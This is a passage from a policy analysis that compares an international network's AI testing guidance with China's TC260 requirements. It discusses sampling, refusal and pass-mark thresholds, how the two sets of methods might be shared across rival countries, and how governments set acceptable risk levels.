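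| Refusals | Out of scope | The model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones |
| Pass mark | None | At least 90% of answers acceptable |

The Chinese requirements are more specific than a small test run on the Network's rule of thumb, and they are statistically stronger in one respect, because they separate models with similar rates of acceptable answers well. With 1,000 random questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass about 99% of tests, while a model at 88% would pass only about 3%.

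The test's usefulness depends on which answers it counts as acceptable. Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "core socialist values", so a model could lose marks for an accurate answer about Chinese politics. The sampling method would work just as well with questions about medical errors, so a health ministry could copy it without the political content.

A company could also follow both documents by drawing its 1,000 questions at random, as TC260 requires, then keeping logs and checking its AI grader, as the Network recommends. The most important difference is that only TC260 sets a pass mark, so the two documents do not conflict on that point.

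### Will the guidance become a bloc standard?

The guidance would become a bloc standard if the countries left out refused to adopt it and had an alternative that conflicted with it. The conflict matters because using different documents does little harm if the results are still comparable.

The best evidence that outsiders might refuse the Network's guidance comes from the US government. On 13 February 2026 NIST announced the eight points of agreement and said CAISI's aims in the Network include technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The British announcement of the same eight points contains no similar statements.

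A Chinese official who wanted to reject the guidance could quote that announcement. Brazilian or Indonesian officials might also wonder whose interests the advice serves. CAISI's influence shows in the references to its draft, and NIST noted that the February agreement reflected many of its own efforts. But a bias towards American companies is hard to find in the advice itself. Keeping logs and separating practice questions from test questions would expose a weak model equally well whether it was American or Chinese.

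Chinese testers have already been willing to use Western methods. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with Britain's Inspect. At CnAISDA's session in July, Andrew Yao called for open, reproducible tests. Chinese institutions could adopt much of the guidance without mentioning the Network, and they seem much more likely to do this than to endorse it officially.

Outside China, many countries may fail to adopt the guidance because they have nobody to carry out the tests. This would leave gaps in the guidance's worldwide use without creating a rival bloc.

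China has its own alternative to the Network's guidance. Most other countries outside the Network do not yet have one, because WAICO has published no testing advice. WAICO could quickly provide an alternative by translating Chinese standards and training officials to use them. A ministry that already uses Chinese models might find those standards convenient, but it could still take advice from the Network.

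The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the two sets of advice will conflict. Their methods are largely compatible, so any serious conflict would probably come from rules about whose test results are accepted. For example, a European bank might accept a test by a British firm but reject an identical one from Shanghai. ICAO's members recognise one another's airworthiness certificates, but the Network has no similar arrangement for test results.

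Purchasing rules could cause such a split even if the guidance stays voluntary. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI in federal purchasing with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's buying. If federal agencies accepted results only from approved American testers, a Chinese company could follow all of the Network's guidance and still have its product rejected.

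European rules might lead Chinese companies to adopt the Network's methods. According to the guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires valid, reproducible evaluations. A Chinese developer that wanted to follow the code to sell in Europe would have a commercial reason to test much as the Network recommends. Similar market pressure helped bank rules spread, although the EU has far less control over AI than New York and London had over international banking.

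### Methods that rivals can share

The opposing view is that anyone can adopt a sound measurement method, regardless of who wrote it. For example, Chinese and American statisticians will calculate the same margin of error from the same data.

Experts from rival countries have even worked together on how to test military AI. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described a paper on model practices for testing weapons and related systems that contain AI. The paper came from nearly two years of unofficial talks among academics and former officials, with American and Chinese delegations and an international one that included Russians. The participants could not commit their governments, so the paper is weak evidence of what armies will do. But it suggests that specialists can discuss test methods, even for weapons, despite distrust between their countries.

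*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that governments can cooperate in particular fields without first agreeing on broad principles. The researchers studied 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China doesn't belong to the OECD or NATO, so these documents are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept. The argument still applies to AI testing, because governments can run a joint test without agreeing on what a good society looks like, as long as they agree on the set-up.

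China could also gain a vote on some of these methods without joining the Network. NIST has a pilot project that prepares early drafts for formal standards bodies, and one of the first two drafts is a general framework for testing AI. NIST expects the text to change if a standards body takes it up. If that body were the ISO and IEC committee on AI, Chinese experts could help revise the draft, and China would vote on the result. The final standard might closely resemble the American draft, but a Chinese regulator could cite it without endorsing a US Department of Commerce document.

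### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Governments will find it much harder to agree on what to do with the scores. Suppose American and Chinese testers run the same test and both find that a model completes 8% of a set of cyberattacks. One government might allow the model's release because its limit is 10%, while the other blocks it because its limit is 5%. They would be disagreeing about how much danger their citizens should accept, or perhaps about how much they value the model's benefits.

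The Network's members also disagree about limits on AI. The EU places legal duties on developers of the largest models, while the Trump administration objects to global rules that could constrain AI. The ten members could still agree on the guidance because it sets no limits. For the same reason, a government outside the Network could use it without accepting European law or American policy.

However, some decisions about risk are hidden inside the methods. If a model succeeds at a particular cyberattack in 1% of attempts, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 10.5% in eleven and 63% in 100. A regulator who accepts at most a 10% chance would therefore pass the model at ten attempts and fail it at eleven. A regulator worried about a bored teenager might assume a few attempts, while one worried about a foreign army would assume thousands.

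The Network advises testers to choose the number of attempts and the scoring method to suit the purpose of the test. It recommends an average score for typical performance and a worst-case measure for assessing risk. That is reasonable, but two governments could follow this advice and reach opposite conclusions because they fear different attackers. They would need to publish their assumptions about attackers along with the scores.

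Choosing test questions also means deciding what counts as a risk. The Network's members could probably agree with Chinese experts on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since both sides want to prevent that. They would find it almost impossible to agree on a test of political content, because Chinese rules treat as harmful some answers that other governments would treat as free speech.

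The Network has so far avoided most of these disputes by writing about capabilities and leaving risk models as an open question. This will become harder when it turns to AI agents. Before testing an agent that can move money or enter a computer network, testers have to decide which actions count as harmful and how much human supervision to assume. A Kenyan official might put mobile-money fraud first and a Chinese official might start with political stability, but only the Kenyan could argue for that choice during drafting, because China is not a member.
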